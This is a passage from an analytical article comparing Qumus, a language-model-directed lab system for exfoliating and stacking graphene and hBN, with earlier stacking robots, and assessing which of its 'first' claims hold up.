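The table compares Qumus with the four machines that stack two-dimensional materials.

| System | Exfoliation | Flake search | Stacking | Language-model planning | Stacks or devices described | Electrical measurement |
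|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masubuchi and colleagues | By hand | Automatic | Automatic, but a person confirms each alignment | No | One 29-layer stack and five smaller structures | Yes |
| Mannix and Ye | Not needed for grown films | Not needed for grown films | Automatic | No | Several stacks, the tallest with 80 layers | Main tests were optical and structural |
| QPress | By machine | Automatic | By machine | No | Many, but no total given | Yes, in related studies |
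| α-Twist | By hand | Automatic recognition | Automatic | No | About 100 stacks | Yes, including superconductivity in one device |
| Qumus | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic | Yes | One transistor structure | None reported |

### Were the earlier machines only tools?

Shi and colleagues give two reasons for setting Qumus apart from earlier machines. One is that no earlier machine went from peeling to stacking without human help. The August 2026 review supports this, and it is useful evidence because it does not discuss Qumus. According to the review, most groups have automated one step at a time, with the Tokyo robot and QPress as the notable exceptions. But the Tokyo robot could not peel crystals, and QPress needed people to move the samples.

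The other reason is that the earlier machines were only tools, without "the cognitive framework required for scientific inquiry". None of them could explain a plan in words or respond to an unforeseen request, but Yang and colleagues' peeling robot could already iterate.

Earlier machines could also check their own products. The review describes a system by Chen and colleagues (2023) that placed 100 small graphite pads in 100 minutes and tested each one for superlubricity, which is sliding with almost no friction. It used neural networks to help test, pick up and place the pads. In its testing, the system was closer to a complete experiment than Qumus's transistor run, because it measured the property its users wanted.

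In Qumus, machinery and fixed code do the jobs that people did in Tokyo: peeling the crystals, choosing the flakes, confirming each alignment and making the final transfer. The language model decides which job comes next. Shi and colleagues report that every step succeeded in the transistor run, so a fixed script could probably have called the same procedures in the same order. The stronger of the two arguments, that Qumus runs an unbroken chain from peeling to stacking, therefore depends mostly on the kind of engineering that the team calls a tool when other groups build it.

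The best argument for using the language model is that without it, somebody would have to write such a script for each kind of request, with instructions for every failure they could foresee. A physicist can make requests to Qumus without programming anything, and Qumus carried on after a person took its chip away. This is an advantage over the earlier robots, but the published evidence for it so far covers only four kinds of request (a graphene flake, a larger one, a flake of hBN and a transistor), all of which use procedures that the system already had.

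### Which "first" survives?

The claim that Qumus was the first AI to create graphene holds only if "AI" means language-model agents. Courtney and colleagues had already peeled graphene with a machine and found it with an automated microscope, although they loaded the tape by hand. Brookhaven had a mechanical exfoliator and a neural network that recognised graphene. Qumus appears to be the first system in which language-model agents directed the work, so "the first graphene made by language-model agents" would be a fair description.

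The phrase "complex nanodevices" is harder to defend. Qumus stacked two crystals, while α-Twist stacked four, the Tokyo robot 29 and the Chicago robot 80. Whether a robot's work counts as "fabrication" depends on when people add the metal contacts. In Tokyo and Shanxi, people added them after the robot had finished, so the robot seems to have made only a stack. For Qumus, people made the contacts beforehand, so its run ended with something that looks like a complete device. People did the lithography in all three cases.

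The claim that Qumus is the first AI quantum materials experimentalist is almost impossible to test, because Shi and colleagues defined the term themselves. Their main evidence is the search for a larger flake, which looks more like tuning.

A more defensible claim would be that Qumus is the first reported system in which language-model agents took a plain-English request through peeling, flake search, layout and stacking, and ended with graphene and hBN on ready-made contacts. In the transistor run, however, only the hBN went through every step, because Qumus had peeled and found the graphene earlier.

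The one-day lead over the Shanxi team doesn't affect this version of the claim, because α-Twist neither peels crystals nor uses a language model to plan. The lead would matter if "AI" included any program that learns from data, because both teams would then have reported AI-assembled graphene devices within a day of each other. Only the Shanxi team showed that its device worked.
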